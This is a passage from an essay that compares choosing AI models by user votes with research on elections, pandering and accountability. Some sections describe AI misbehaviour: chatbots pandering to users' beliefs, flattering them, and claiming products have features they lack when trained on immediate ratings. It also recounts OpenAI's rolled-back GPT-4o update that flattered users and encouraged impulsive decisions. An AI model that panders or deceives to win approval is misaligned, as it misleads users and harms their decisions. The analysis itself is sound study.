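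*Language Agents as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making* (2025) replaces the simulated players with language models that each learn to express a particular person's views in a group discussion. *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026) discusses the Habermas Machine, which drafts statements of common ground between people who disagree. Its developers trained it to write statements the group would approve of, so it still depends on a kind of vote, but people can criticise a draft before it becomes final.

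In the most direct successor, *Deep reinforcement learning can promote sustainable human behaviour in a common-pool resource problem*, Koster, Pîslar and colleagues (2025) trained a system to maximise the total that players took home rather than to win votes. Each round, the system handed out units from a shared pool, and the players decided how many to keep and how many to return. Whatever they returned grew by 40%, up to the pool's limit of 200 units. In the first experiment, players took home about 150% more under this system than under a proportional rule, and their takings were more equal.

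The researchers then wrote a simple rule that imitated the system. While the pool is low, the rule gives units mainly to those who returned the most, and it divides them more equally as the pool fills. If the pool holds R units, the weight on equal shares is (R/200)^22, which is about 10% when the pool is 90% full and 51% when it is 97% full. Simulations by other researchers in *Exploring cooperation mechanisms via deep reinforcement learning in network common-pool resource games* (2026) also favoured adaptive rules over fixed ones.

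A retrained AI system then earned players more in total than the simple rule did, but players rated the simple rule as fairer and easier to understand, and were more eager to play under it again. A vote might therefore have selected the rule that earned them less. However, different groups rated each system, so no one voted between the two. The researchers had also explained how the simple rule worked, but had told players only the AI system's goal. Players may have had good reason to prefer the simple rule, because it divided the earnings more equally.

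## When the popular answer beats the correct one

Even voters who all want the same thing can be wrong about how to get it. A version that tells them what they already believe can then win votes from one that gives them better advice.

Maskin and Tirole (2004), in *The Politician and the Judge*, say an official panders by choosing an action because it is popular rather than because it is right for society. *Pander Score* (2026) defines pandering similarly for language models. A model panders when its support for a factual claim moves toward the user's apparent opinion more than any new evidence from the user justifies.

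Suppose a user with a cough expects a chatbot to recommend antibiotics, but the chatbot has good reason to think the illness is viral. If it recommends them anyway because the user expects it to, it is pandering. If it explains why antibiotics won't help, it is trying to persuade the user, and if it invents a study to support its advice, it is deceiving them. If it suggests syrup because the user hates pills, it is just being responsive, because the user is the authority on that preference. A chatbot can pander and deceive at the same time, but it can also pander without saying anything false, for example by mentioning only the cases in which antibiotics help.

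As with other behaviour that wins votes, a version can come to pander without intending to.

### Being right 80% of the time and losing

Suppose users ask questions with two possible answers, A and B, and each time they correctly believe A has a 70% chance of being right. One version of a chatbot always answers A, so it is right 70% of the time. Another follows its own evidence, which points to the right answer 80% of the time.

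The two versions disagree only when the evidence favours B:

1. B is right and the evidence favours it in 0.3 × 0.8 = 24% of questions.
2. A is right but the evidence wrongly favours B in 0.7 × 0.2 = 14%.
3. The evidence therefore favours B in 38% of questions, and B is right in 24/38, or about 63%, of those.

Suppose the two versions answer a question differently and users then vote between them. Users choose the version that was right if the truth comes out before the vote, and the version that said A otherwise. Let q be the probability that the truth comes out before the vote. The version that said B wins only if the truth comes out and B is right, which has probability 0.63q. This is more than half only if q is above about 0.79.

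If the truth becomes known half the time, the version that follows its evidence is right on 63% of the disputed questions but wins only 32% of the votes on them. Better evidence helps this version only up to a point.

| Reliability of the evidence | Chance that B is right when the evidence favours it | Chance of the truth coming out that honesty needs to win |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 63% | 79% |
| 90% | 79% | 63% |
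| 99% | 98% | 51% |
| 100% | 100% | 50% |

Even a version that is never wrong loses most of these votes if the truth comes out less than half the time.

The result depends heavily on how users vote when they don't learn the truth. If A wins only 60% of those votes and the evidence is 80% reliable, the truth has to come out just 43% of the time for honesty to have the advantage. If users instead choose at random, any chance of the truth coming out is enough.

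### Why sensible voters reward the popular answer

Voters who choose A when they have learned nothing may be acting sensibly. In a 2001 model by Brandice Canes-Wrone, Michael Herron and Kenneth Shotts, a leader knows more than the voters about which policy is best, but the voters are unsure of the leader's competence. Voters may or may not see the policy's results before choosing between the leader and a challenger.

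The chatbot example can show why a popular choice looks competent. Suppose half of all versions are experts that always know the right answer, and the other half have evidence that is 80% reliable. If they all follow their evidence, the experts answer A 70% of the time and the others 62% of the time. A user who hears A should therefore raise the chance that the version is an expert from 50% to 53%, and a user who hears B should lower it to 44%. An article from Stanford's business school (Stanford GSB, 2011) quotes the phrase "asymmetric burden of proof" for this disadvantage of unpopular choices.

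The model also predicts when leaders will pander. As Chipman (2016), in *Political Machinations*, explains, a newly elected leader can choose an unpopular but better policy because voters have time to see that it works. Close to an election, they probably won't see the results before they vote, so the leader has more reason to do what is popular. Pandering is also most tempting in a close race. A leader who is far ahead can afford to be unpopular, and one who is far behind may need voters to change their minds. (In some cases, a leader can even gain by choosing a policy that is both unpopular and wrong.)

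When developers test chatbots, users commonly vote soon after seeing the answers, and the vote is often close because the developer built the new version from the current one. If the two versions are otherwise nearly equal, slightly more agreement with users can decide which one the developer keeps.

### When the middle is wrong for everyone

In the earlier examples about caution, the centre was a compromise between people who wanted different things. McMurray (2022), in *Polarization and pandering in common-interest elections*, studies voters who all want the same result but disagree about which policy will achieve it. In that case, moving to the centre can make everyone worse off.

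One of McMurray's examples is a recession. Some economic theories recommend a large stimulus and others recommend none. If one of them is right, a medium-sized stimulus will be either much too large or much too small.

Suppose no stimulus is at −1, a medium one is at 0 and a large one is at 1, and the loss is the squared distance from the right policy. The medium stimulus has a loss of 1 whether the right policy is no stimulus or a large one. A voter who is 60% sure that a large stimulus is right expects a loss of 0.4 × 4 = 1.6 from choosing it, and so prefers the medium one. Only a voter more than 75% sure would choose the large one.

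But suppose there are 1,000 such voters, each with an independent 60% chance of being right. If they had to choose between the two extremes, the majority would almost certainly be right and the loss would be close to zero. A candidate who offers the medium stimulus can beat either extreme, because each voter is individually unsure. Once both candidates offer it, the voters can no longer use the election to pool what they know. *Ideology as Opinion* (McMurray, 2011), which uses an earlier version of the model, proves that two rivals who care only about winning both go to the centre, although everyone knows in advance that it is not the best policy.

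The benefit of keeping the rivals apart depends on how often the majority is right. If voters all rely on the same misleading source, the majority may be right only 60% of the time. A choice between the extremes then has an expected loss of 1.6. The best positions for the rivals are −0.2 and 0.2, which reduce the loss only from 1 to 0.96.

McMurray thinks the pull towards the centre is weak in large elections. Voters in the 2022 model vote strategically, based on what other people's opinions must be if their own vote decides the result. A large electorate of such voters almost always chooses the better policy, even if it is extreme, so candidates gain little by moderating.

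For example, suppose the best policy is equally likely to be anywhere between −1 and 1. Candidates who care only about policy stand at −0.5 and 0.5. If they also value winning as much as avoiding a policy half a unit from the best one, they move only to −0.44 and 0.44. They meet at the centre only if they value winning at least eight times that much.

This is less reassuring for vote-selected AI. People who compare two chatbot answers probably don't imagine that everyone else's votes are tied. Selection by votes alone also gives no weight to whether the advice works, so it resembles competition between candidates who care only about winning. So the median position may be a good prediction of what wins even when it is bad advice. For example, half a course of antibiotics might appeal to users who are unsure whether an infection is bacterial or viral, but it would be wrong in either case.

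### Can voters see through pandering?

Voters who expect pandering may stop rewarding it. In the example with expert and non-expert versions, if the non-experts always answered A, only an expert would ever answer B. Voters who understood this would prefer versions that answered B.

If users were fully rational, the non-experts would pander just often enough that users could infer nothing about competence from an answer. They would go against their evidence in about 21% of the cases where it favoured B, and their overall accuracy would fall from 80% to about 78%. If users instead kept rewarding the popular answer without considering why the version gave it, that accuracy would fall to 70%.

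The political economist Steve Callander, whose work Chipman describes, argues that lying in campaigns is similarly self-limiting because voters value sincerity, as they do in Kartik and McAfee's model. Chatbot users don't seem to discount flattery this way. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) found that flattery made users trust a model more.

*Information Revelation in Constant-Sum Games* (Kartik, Squintani and Tinn, 2024) shows that rational voters can push candidates into the opposite error. Suppose voters start with a best guess of 0 for the right level of some policy. Each of two candidates has a separate reading of that level, as uncertain as the voters' guess. A candidate's best estimate is then midway between the reading and 0, which is half the reading.

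If the readings are 6 and 4, honest candidates propose 3 and 2. Voters who can work out both readings have more evidence than either candidate, and their best estimate is (6 + 4)/3, or about 3.3, so they elect the candidate who proposed 3. The more extreme candidate always wins this way, which gives each candidate a reason to exaggerate.

Kartik and colleagues call this anti-pandering. In the stable outcome they found, each candidate proposes two-thirds of their own reading, which gives 4 and 2.7. These are equally far from 3.3, so voters are indifferent between them. Moderate pandering would help voters, because the winner tends to be the candidate whose reading was too extreme.

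Competition still leaves much of the candidates' information unused. Kartik and colleagues prove that, under fairly general conditions, voters do no better in any stable outcome than by relying on one well-informed candidate. If the average squared error is 1 when everyone ignores the evidence, it is 0.56 with anti-pandering, 0.5 with one candidate's honest estimate and 0.33 with both readings combined. Full pandering, in which both candidates propose 0, is also a stable outcome, so the theory doesn't determine which error to expect.

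Voters can make candidates exaggerate only if the voters can infer the evidence behind a proposal. A chatbot user may be able to infer that evidence on a familiar subject, but people often ask for advice because they can't judge the evidence themselves.

Experience may not teach users which version gives good advice. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026), 500 people had short conversations with three unlabelled chatbots, and 54.6% chose to continue with the one that affirmed their views. In a three-week trial with 1,364 participants, people assigned to such a chatbot felt increasingly understood by it, but ended up slightly less satisfied with their real-world social interactions than people assigned to a neutral one (5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale).

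This is weak evidence that experience doesn't help, because nobody in the longer trial used more than one of the chatbots. But it does show how voters can miss a drawback. The affirming chatbot felt good to use, and users had no direct way to tell that it had affected how they felt about their friends.

Such effects can be hard even for researchers to detect. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (2026) describes a four-week trial in which the type of chatbot use researchers assigned had no significant effect on the outcomes they measured. People who chose to use the chatbot more had worse outcomes, but their problems may have caused the heavy use rather than resulted from it.

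Reputation may restrain a company more than it restrains any one version of its chatbot. A company that expects to sell chatbots for years has a reason to become known for good advice, and like a new leader with an unpopular policy, it has time to be proved right. But to earn that reputation, it must sometimes reject a version that won the vote.

### Votes in seconds and harm after months

In the worked example, an honest chatbot can win the vote only if users have at least a 79% chance of already knowing how its advice turned out. Suppose the results come to light at a steady rate, after 60 days on average. If users vote 30 seconds after reading an answer, that chance is about six in a million. To raise it to 79%, the developer would have to wait about 94 days before collecting votes.

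Developers rarely wait that long. Cursor's training cycle takes about five hours, and the half-life of a model in Vercel's data was about six weeks. By the time bad advice causes harm, the company may have replaced the version that gave it, and users may blame the successor. Some mistakes never come to light. For example, if a chatbot encourages someone to end a friendship, that person won't find out how a reconciliation would have gone.

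Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, measured how much difference delaying the rating can make. They asked 200 people to shop with the help of a chatbot that knew product features the shoppers couldn't see. The researchers had trained one chatbot on ratings given straight after a conversation and another on ratings given after the customer learned how the purchase turned out. The shoppers rated their chatbot once after deciding whether to buy, and again after any buyers had found out whether the product met their needs.

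| Measure | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on later ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the result (out of 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the result (out of 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

A vote before the result would have been close to a tie, but the second chatbot would probably have won clearly afterwards. In simulated tests, training on immediate ratings also taught chatbots to claim that products had features they lacked. A language model playing the customer gave those ratings, so the experiment doesn't show how strongly real customers' ratings would have this effect. The shoppers' own ratings are better evidence, but the shoppers saw the results in minutes rather than months, and could easily tell which advice had caused them.

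During training, Liang and colleagues used a language model to simulate what would happen after the purchase instead of waiting for real results. The evaluator used this simulation to rate the conversation. The simulation can be wrong, but the chatbot can't improve its simulated results by making false promises that aren't shown to the simulator. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that the method will be harder to apply to advice whose effects go through many stages.

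An easier approach is to ask voters to predict the long-term effect. In *Diagnosing and Repairing Persona Collapse in LLM Advice*, Kumar, Vold and colleagues (2026) asked experienced advice-givers to rank replies to personal problems twice, first by what the person would want now and then by what would help them make progress. Raters judged one specially trained model about equal to the original on what people would want, but better at helping them make progress. They also thought its replies were more likely to do harm. The raters didn't have to live with the advice, so their predictions can't replace real outcomes. But the two rankings separate judgements that an ordinary vote combines.

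Votes can fail to reflect even effects that appear within the same session. *Worth the Wait* (2026) found that long waits for answers made people less likely to keep asking questions, but a longer wait had no detectable effect on their votes when they watched the answer appear.

### The cost of protecting decisions from voters

If voters can't judge results in time, someone else could decide. Maskin and Tirole compare decisions made directly by voters, by a politician who must face re-election, and by a judge whom voters can't remove.

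Their model has two decisions, one before an election and one after. Officials know which action is right, but voters don't know whether an official shares their aims or has opposite ones. Suppose voters think the popular action has a 70% chance of being right each time, and 80% of officials share the voters' aims. The table gives the average number of right decisions out of two.

| Who decides | Right decisions |
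|---|---|
| Voters | 1.40 |
| A judge | 1.60 |
| A politician who cares most about staying in office, with no feedback before the election | 1.50 |
| A politician who cares most about making the preferred choice, with no feedback | 1.66 |
| A politician who cares most about staying in office, with fast feedback | 1.80 |

Without feedback, a politician who wants to stay in office takes the popular action first and, after re-election, does whatever they prefer. This arrangement is never better than the better of the other two. A politician who cares more about the decision than about staying in office doesn't pander, and voters can use the first choice as a clue to whether the politician shares their aims.

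When feedback is fast, even a politician whose aims oppose the voters' makes the right first choice, because voters would probably find out about a wrong one. If politicians value staying in office twice as much as making the choice they prefer, full pandering can persist only when the chance of feedback is 25% or less. When the chance is above 50%, the politician takes the right action. The 25% limit rises toward 50% as politicians value office more, and 50% is also the figure that a version with perfect evidence needed in the worked example.

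A developer who overrules users' votes is in the judge's position. Overruling votes protects good but unpopular answers, but it removes the users' main check on a developer whose aims differ from theirs. If only 60% of officials shared the voters' aims, a judge would make 1.2 right decisions on average, fewer than the 1.4 that voters would make themselves. Shielding a decision-maker from votes is therefore a good idea only if the decision-maker is more likely to share the voters' aims than the voters are to be right.

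Maskin and Tirole find the case for a judge strongest when voters know little about the question, when finding the answer is expensive, and when results take a long time to appear. A politician who may lose office for acting on expensive research has less reason to pay for it and more reason to pay for opinion polls. A judge is also the better choice when the majority is very likely to seriously harm a minority, as in the 60–40 example. But Maskin and Tirole would give judges narrower powers than politicians, because voters can't remove a judge whose decisions show bad aims.

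A compromise is to keep the vote but give voters better information. Maskin and Tirole suggest independent evaluators, such as the US government's auditors, who report on officials' performance but make no decisions. For a chatbot, evaluators could check how its advice turned out and publish the results before users vote on the next version. Maskin and Tirole would make the evaluators unaccountable to voters, because an evaluator who needed votes would have the same reason to pander.

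## When human elections serve voters and when they fail them

Elections can serve voters in two ways. Officials who want to keep their jobs have a reason to do good work, and voters can replace those who do badly. Both effects depend on what voters can observe and what alternatives they have. Researchers have tested these effects by comparing officials who face re-election with similar officials who don't, and by studying sudden changes in who votes or what voters know. None of these studies involved AI, so applying them to votes between AI systems is inference.

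### Governors who can't run again

Many US states limit how many terms a governor can serve, so governors in their final term cannot run for re-election. In *Does Electoral Accountability Affect Economic Policy Choices?* (1995), Besley and Case studied governors between 1950 and 1986 and found that taxes and spending were higher in final terms, at least under Democrats. This suggested that the hope of re-election restrains governors. A working-paper version also reported effects on minimum wages and workers' compensation. But when Besley and Case later extended their data to the mid-1990s, the difference in taxes and spending had gradually disappeared.

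*Disentangling Accountability and Competence in Elections* (Alt, Bueno de Mesquita and Rose, 2011) proposed an explanation that separates the two ways elections can help. For example, suppose half of all politicians are competent. A competent governor always manages the economy well if they work hard, and succeeds 60% of the time if they don't. An incompetent governor never succeeds. Voters re-elect only governors who succeed.

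| Governor | Chance of being competent | Works hard if competent | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| First term, can't run again | 50% | No | 30% |
| First term, can run again | 50% | Yes | 50% |
| Second term, can't run again | 100% | No | 60% |

The hope of re-election raises a first-term governor's chance of success from 30% to 50%. Governors in their second and final term don't work hard because they can't be re-elected, but they succeed 60% of the time because voters have already removed the incompetent ones.

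In states that allow only one term, governors do worse than governors elsewhere who can run again (30% versus 50%). In states that allow two, governors who can't run again do better than those who can (60% versus 50%), and elections seem to do harm. Fourteen states switched from one term to two between 1965 and 1992, so a growing share of governors in their final terms had already won reelection.

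Alt and colleagues used those fourteen states to estimate both effects. They compared first-term governors who couldn't run again with two other groups: first-term governors who could, and second-term governors who couldn't. The other two groups taxed and spent about 3% to 5% less, and their states paid slightly less to borrow. Economic growth was about 0.7 percentage points a year higher under first-term governors who could run again and about 0.45 points higher under second-term governors, though the second difference could be due to chance.

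The figures on growth and borrowing are the most persuasive. Lower spending is good for voters only if they get the same services for less money, and the study doesn't show that they did. Many of the fourteen states are in the South. A state might also have changed its rule because of the governor it had at the time, but leaving out those governors didn't weaken the results. The second-term advantage combines the effects of selection and experience, because a re-elected governor has had four more years to learn the job.

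A vote can improve AI systems directly only by selecting better versions, because an AI version doesn't work harder when a vote is coming. The developer does have an incentive to do better work, since it has to win the next vote too. Selection works in the example because voters judge governors by their results, but chatbot users seldom see the results of a chatbot's work before they vote.

A strong incentive to win re-election can also make it harder for voters to select good politicians, because those who disagree with voters may hide it. Smart and Sturm, in *Term Limits and Electoral Accountability*, show that a two-term limit can leave voters better off overall. The limit makes re-election less valuable, so more politicians follow their own preferences in their first term, and voters can remove the ones they disagree with. Similarly, a developer who tunes every version to win side-by-side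 comparisons may make good and bad versions harder to tell apart.

### What audits revealed about Brazilian mayors

In 2003, Brazil's federal government began choosing towns and cities by lottery and auditing the federal money they had received. Teams of 10 to 15 auditors spent about ten days in each place, and the government published their findings. In São Francisco do Conde, for example, auditors found that a firm had received R$5 million for nine kilometres of road that should have cost about R$1 million. The firm had also given the mayor's family an apartment.

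The lottery picked some places before the 2004 local elections and others afterwards. In *Exposing Corrupt Politicians*, Ferraz and Finan (2008) used this difference in timing to test whether voters act on such information. Among 373 mayors who could run for a second term, they compared those audited before the vote with those audited after it who had the same number of corruption violations.

On average, mayors whose audits came before the vote did no worse than the others. But if the audit found two violations, publishing it before the election cut the mayor's chance of re-election by 7 percentage points, and three violations cut it by almost 14. In places with one local radio station, two violations cut that chance by 11 points, and a report that found no corruption raised it by 17. Voters seem to have assumed that mayors steal a little, and changed their votes only when a mayor proved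 better or worse than that.

The lottery decided when the audits happened, but not which places had corrupt mayors or radio stations, so other differences could explain part of the radio effect. Ferraz and Finan got similar results after adjusting for education, population and political competition. They had no direct evidence that voters heard about the audits, but newspapers reported that candidates used them in their campaigns. In one small city, the challenger showed the report on a large screen in the town centre, and the mayor lost by 200 votes.

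Later experiments were less encouraging. In the Metaketa trials, coordinated research teams in several countries, including Brazil, Mexico and Uganda, gave voters information about their politicians' performance shortly before an election. On average, this had almost no effect on how people voted, which suggests that publishing good information isn't enough to change an election. One possible reason is that voters often received the information privately, whereas the Brazilian audits became a public issue that rival candidates could campaign on.

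Independent tests of AI systems are similar to audits. They would probably change users' votes only if users heard about the results and found them surprising. They can hardly affect votes on a site such as Arena, which hides the models' names, so voters can judge a model only by the answers in front of them.

### How much re-election restrains theft

Brazilian mayors can serve only two terms in a row, so those in their second term can't run for reelection. Using the same audits, Ferraz and Finan (2011), in *Electoral Accountability and Corruption*, found that first-term mayors misappropriated 27% less federal money than second-term mayors. A typical municipality received about $2 million and lost about $55,000 more if its mayor couldn't run again.

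In their model, re-election reduces theft without ending it, because a corrupt mayor compares the money available now with the value of a second term. Suppose bribes are equally likely to be worth anything from nothing to $20,000, holding office is worth $5,000 in itself, and the mayor values future gains at 80% of present ones. The mayor accepts every bribe in the second term, so that term is worth 0.8 × ($10,000 for the average bribe + $5,000), or $12,000. In the first term, the mayor therefore refuses any bribe below $12,000 and accepts any above it.

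Voters also learn little from good behaviour in this example. If half of all mayors are honest, and corrupt ones behave well 60% of the time, a mayor who behaved well in the first term has only a 62.5% chance of being honest. By the same reasoning, the fear of losing users should stop an AI company from exploiting them in small ways, but not when the company would gain more than their future business is worth.

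Ferraz and Finan tested whether second-term mayors steal more because they have had longer to learn how. Second-term mayors still stole more than first-term mayors with equal political experience. Ferraz and Finan also found similar results when they compared places where the incumbent had barely won re-election with places where the incumbent had barely lost. They can't entirely rule out learning, but it wouldn't easily explain why the gap was larger where elections were competitive.

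The gap between first-term and second-term mayors was large in places without local media and small in places with local media or a public prosecutor. Publicity and the threat of prosecution can restrain a mayor in any term, which may explain the small gap. Voters need information to punish a corrupt mayor, but even without a local radio station they can notice that a clinic was never built. Ferraz and Finan's results also fit the idea that re-election matters less for violations voters are unlikely to notice.

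### Rewarding relief and ignoring prevention

Good work by officials can be as hard for voters to notice as theft. In *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, Healy and Malhotra (2009) compared US counties in the five presidential elections from 1988 to 2004 to measure how votes for the president's party changed with federal spending on disaster relief and on disaster preparation, such as flood protection.

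Raising relief spending in a county from $1 to $10 per person gained the president's party about 0.8 percentage points of the vote, or roughly one vote for every $27,000. Spending on preparation had no detectable effect on votes, yet each dollar reduced disaster damage by an estimated $7 over the next four years and about $15 in total. From 1985 to 2004, the government spent an average of $3.05 billion a year on relief and $195 million on preparation.

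The estimated benefit is imprecise, and its standard error suggests the saving over four years could plausibly be anywhere from about $1.60 to $13. Healy and Malhotra also point out that $7 is an average over past projects, which may have been the most urgent, so an extra dollar might save less. The vote results are harder to dismiss because they compare each county with itself over time and held up when Healy and Malhotra adjusted for income, race and other federal spending.

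*The Politics of Disaster Prevention* (Gilens, Mendelberg and Short, 2024) argues that voters do value prevention, though these results could suggest otherwise. In large surveys, most Americans preferred spending on prevention to spending on relief and said they would reward candidates who provided it. This held even when respondents had to accept higher taxes or cuts elsewhere. On real ballots, proposals for disaster prevention were as likely to pass as other measures.

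Both findings can be true. People learn about a prevention policy when they judge it in a survey or ballot measure, but a president's spending on flood defences rarely makes the news. Gilens and colleagues also cite research in which state legislators underestimated how much their voters care about prevention. Officials who make that mistake have little reason to publicise prevention work, so voters may never learn about it.

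However, visibility alone doesn't explain what voters reward. Healy and Malhotra found that voters rewarded relief paid directly to individuals, such as compensation for lost crops, but not collective relief such as clearing debris, which people can easily see. Perhaps voters didn't know that the federal government had paid for the collective relief, or they cared more about money they received themselves.

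People who compare AI systems may similarly overlook prevention. Suppose one coding assistant writes a secure program, while another leaves a security flaw and later repairs it impressively. A user might well give the second assistant more credit. A side-by-side comparison wouldn't help much unless the user knew how to look for the flaw.

### Errors that get noticed and errors that don't

Elections can also distort decisions if voters notice one kind of mistake more than another. Judges stand for re-election in 39 US states, and most voters know very little about their sentencing records. *Accountability and Coercion* (Huber and Gordon, 2004) proposes that voters are more likely to hear about a sentence that was too light than one that was too harsh. A single well-known case can decide what voters think of a judge. If so, judges who want to keep their jobs will give harsher sentences as an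 election approaches.

Huber and Gordon tested this on 22,095 criminal cases in Pennsylvania from the 1990s and found that judges did become more punitive. Knowt's study guide *Accountability and Coercion* gives their estimate of the total effect as 1,818 to 2,705 years in prison, or about 30 to 45 days per case if spread evenly. Researchers have since found similar cycles in Kansas, Washington and North Carolina.

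Elections may correct judges who are more lenient than voters want. *Electoral Connection in Court* (2023) offers some support for this, finding that judges who kept sentencing the same way while their districts became more conservative won re-election less often. But it's hard to defend a sentence that depends on the date of the next election. If voters want the same thing throughout a judge's term, a judge who is harsher just before an election than just after the previous one can't be matching their wishes both times.

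The votes people cast on AI systems are probably lopsided too. A user notices at once when a chatbot refuses a request or admits that it doesn't know something, but may never discover that a confident answer was wrong. Selection by such votes would favour versions that answer too readily. This would happen even if users considered a needless refusal and a wrong answer equally bad, because they would vote against only the errors they noticed.

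### Credit and blame

Even when voters can see results, they may reward or punish the wrong person. The political scientists Christopher Achen and Larry Bartels argue that when times are bad, voters punish whoever is in office, whether or not that person could have done anything about it. They call this blind retrospection. LegBranch's *How do electoral incentives affect legislator behavior?* quotes their conclusion that "election outcomes are essentially random choices among the available parties."

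Achen and Bartels's best-known example is the 1916 presidential election. They argued that New Jersey beach communities turned against President Woodrow Wilson after several fatal shark attacks that summer. Fowler and Hall examined shark attacks throughout US history and found little evidence that they affect presidential elections.

Other evidence also suggests that voters aren't completely blind. Achen and Bartels found that incumbents lose votes after droughts and floods, but Healy and Malhotra separated the damage a disaster did from the government's response. They found that voters rewarded relief and that the damage itself had no clear effect. There may be a small penalty for damage, since the estimated penalty was about twice as large in the year before an election. Alt and colleagues cite research in which voters judged governors by their state's economy relative to the national economy,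 which is a sensible way to discount events that no governor controls.

Voters' response to the Brazilian audits is also hard to reconcile with random voting, because they punished mayors with many violations and, where there was local radio, rewarded those with none. But an audit report names the person responsible and describes the offence. It is much harder for voters to judge an incumbent when they know only that prices have risen.

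In a side-by-side test, two AI systems receive the same request from the same person at the same time, so neither gets an easier question. In this respect, users may be better able to compare their options than voters, who never see how the losing candidate would have handled the same recession.

This advantage probably disappears in longer use. Someone whose project fails after three months may have used several AI tools, ignored some of their advice and been unlucky, so a rating then would partly measure the person's circumstances. A live A/B test partly solves this problem, because luck should average out across two large, randomly chosen groups of users. The company can then learn which version led to better results, even if no single user can, but it has to measure those results instead of asking each user which version is to blame.

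### Learning before the vote

Voters in the Brazilian study could punish a mayor only if the audit came before the election. Officials also behave differently as an election approaches. Pennsylvania's judges became harsher, and Brazilian mayors who could run again brought in more federal money for public works than those who couldn't, with the gap growing closer to the election. Voters may get better service near an election, or only more visible service.

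Delay doesn't fully explain why voters ignore disaster prevention. Healy and Malhotra found that voters didn't reward even projects that began and ended within one presidential term, for which the president could easily have claimed credit. They also found that relief spending over three years had about the same effect on votes as relief spending in the last year, so voters don't seem to remember only the most recent months.

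An AI version shouldn't have an electoral cycle, since it normally gives the same kinds of answers before and after the vote. The developer might still change the product once it has won, for example by making answers shorter to save money. The more serious problem, described in the previous section, is that users often vote within seconds on advice whose results will take months to appear. Like the Brazilians who got the audit report after the election, they vote before they have the evidence, and many of them will never get it.

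### Having someone better to vote for

Voters can use what they know only if the election is close enough for their votes to matter and the alternative is better. Ferraz and Finan found that first-term mayors with a large electoral advantage could get away with more corruption. *How Elections Matter* (List and Sturm, 2006) found a similar pattern in US environmental policy.

Their model relies on single-issue voters, like the opponents of gun control in the earlier example. Suppose 46 of 100 voters always support the left-wing party and 44 always support the right-wing party. Another seven vote only for environmental protection and three vote only against it. A left-wing governor who personally opposes a new environmental law gets 53 votes by passing it and 49 by blocking it, so a governor who wants to stay in office will probably pass it. If 60 voters always supported the left and 30 always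 supported the right, the governor could block the law and still win.

List and Sturm tested whether elections affect environmental policy by comparing governors who could run again with governors who couldn't. When a governor had no election left to win, policy became less green in states with many committed environmentalists and greener in states with few. Governors with overwhelming support adjusted their environmental policy much less to win votes.

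Elections made governors respond to people who cared strongly about a subject that most voters ignored, which may be good if the policy does the others little harm. But the three voters on the losing side also cared strongly, and the governor overruled them because they were outnumbered. If the law made everyone's electricity slightly more expensive, most voters might be worse off without ever voting on it.

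An election challenger has often never held the office, whereas people who test AI systems can see both versions do the job. But if both versions come from the same developer, they may share the faults that matter most. A user who thinks both versions disclose too much personal data can't vote against that.

A vote between rival companies' systems offers a wider choice. But a company whose users can't easily leave is probably in much the same position as a mayor with a safe seat. It can lose some goodwill without losing its customers, so it has less reason to fix what they dislike.

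### Whose votes count

The most impressive improvements in voters' lives came from changes in who could vote effectively. *Voting Technology, Political Responsiveness, and Infant Health* (Fujiwara, 2015) studied Brazil's switch from paper ballots to electronic voting machines. On paper, voters had to write the name or number of each candidate they chose, and one state had 1,265 candidates for the state legislature alone. Nearly a quarter of Brazilian adults couldn't read or write a simple note, and many voters left their ballots blank or made mistakes that invalidated them.

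The machines had a number pad like a telephone's, showed the chosen candidate's photograph, and warned voters who typed an invalid number. The government had introduced them mainly to make counting faster and cheaper, but they also greatly reduced wasted votes.

In 1998, there weren't enough machines for every municipality, so only those with more than 40,500 registered voters got them. Fujiwara compared municipalities just above and just below that cutoff. The machines raised the number of valid votes for state legislators by more than 10% of turnout, and the effect was larger where more people were illiterate. Left-wing parties also gained.

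Fujiwara tested whether policy changed by comparing states that got the machines sooner with states that got them later. In a state where 70% of voters lived in places above the limit, those voters switched in 1998 and the other 30% switched in 2002. In a state with only 30% above the limit, the other 70% switched in 2002. If the machines affected health spending, it should have grown faster in the first state after 1998 and in the second after 2002.

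Spending followed this pattern. Giving about a tenth of voters an effective vote raised the share of state budgets spent on health by 3.4 percentage points, and health spending by 34% over eight years. Among mothers with little education, the share who had more than seven prenatal visits rose by 7 percentage points, and the share of babies with low birth weight fell by half a percentage point. Neither share changed among more educated mothers, who were more likely to use private doctors.

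Brazil has only 27 states, a small number for such a comparison. But an unrelated cause could explain the results only if it favoured one group of states after the first election and the other group after the next, and helped only less educated mothers. Fujiwara found no similar pattern in general economic conditions or in spending by local governments, which got the machines on a different schedule.

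An earlier extension of the vote in the United States seems to have had similar effects. Miller (2008), in *Women's Suffrage, Political Responsiveness, and Child Survival in American History*, found that local spending on public health rose suddenly after women gained the vote. The money paid for door-to-door campaigns to teach hygiene, and child mortality fell by 8% to 15%, or about 20,000 deaths a year nationwide. Legislators changed how they voted immediately after the suffrage laws, which a gradual change in attitudes wouldn't easily explain, even if the states that gave women the vote early were already more interested in child health.

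Voters had an easier task in these cases than in the others, because they didn't have to read an audit or imagine a flood that never happened. Poor Brazilians could tell from their own experience whether they could see a doctor, and politicians had more reason to care once those people's votes counted. Whether elections improve policy also depends partly on which voters a researcher has in mind. Fujiwara treats higher spending as a gain for voters, while Alt and colleagues treat lower spending as one.

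This suggests that AI developers should check whose votes get lost. People who write in their second language, or who find long answers hard to read, may skip comparisons or choose almost at random. A developer who discards such votes as noise would lose these people's preferences, much as Brazil's paper ballots lost votes. Shorter answers, or a simpler way to compare them, might show that these people have clear preferences.

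## What happens to language models selected by approval

The GPT-4o update that passed OpenAI's user test in April 2025 flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions.

OpenAI completed the release on a Friday. By Sunday, the company had concluded from early usage and feedback that something was wrong, and that night it changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

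User approval influenced the update twice, first in training and then in testing. In training, OpenAI rewards a model's answers using several signals, such as whether they are correct, helpful, safe and popular with users. The update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. OpenAI believes that this and other changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

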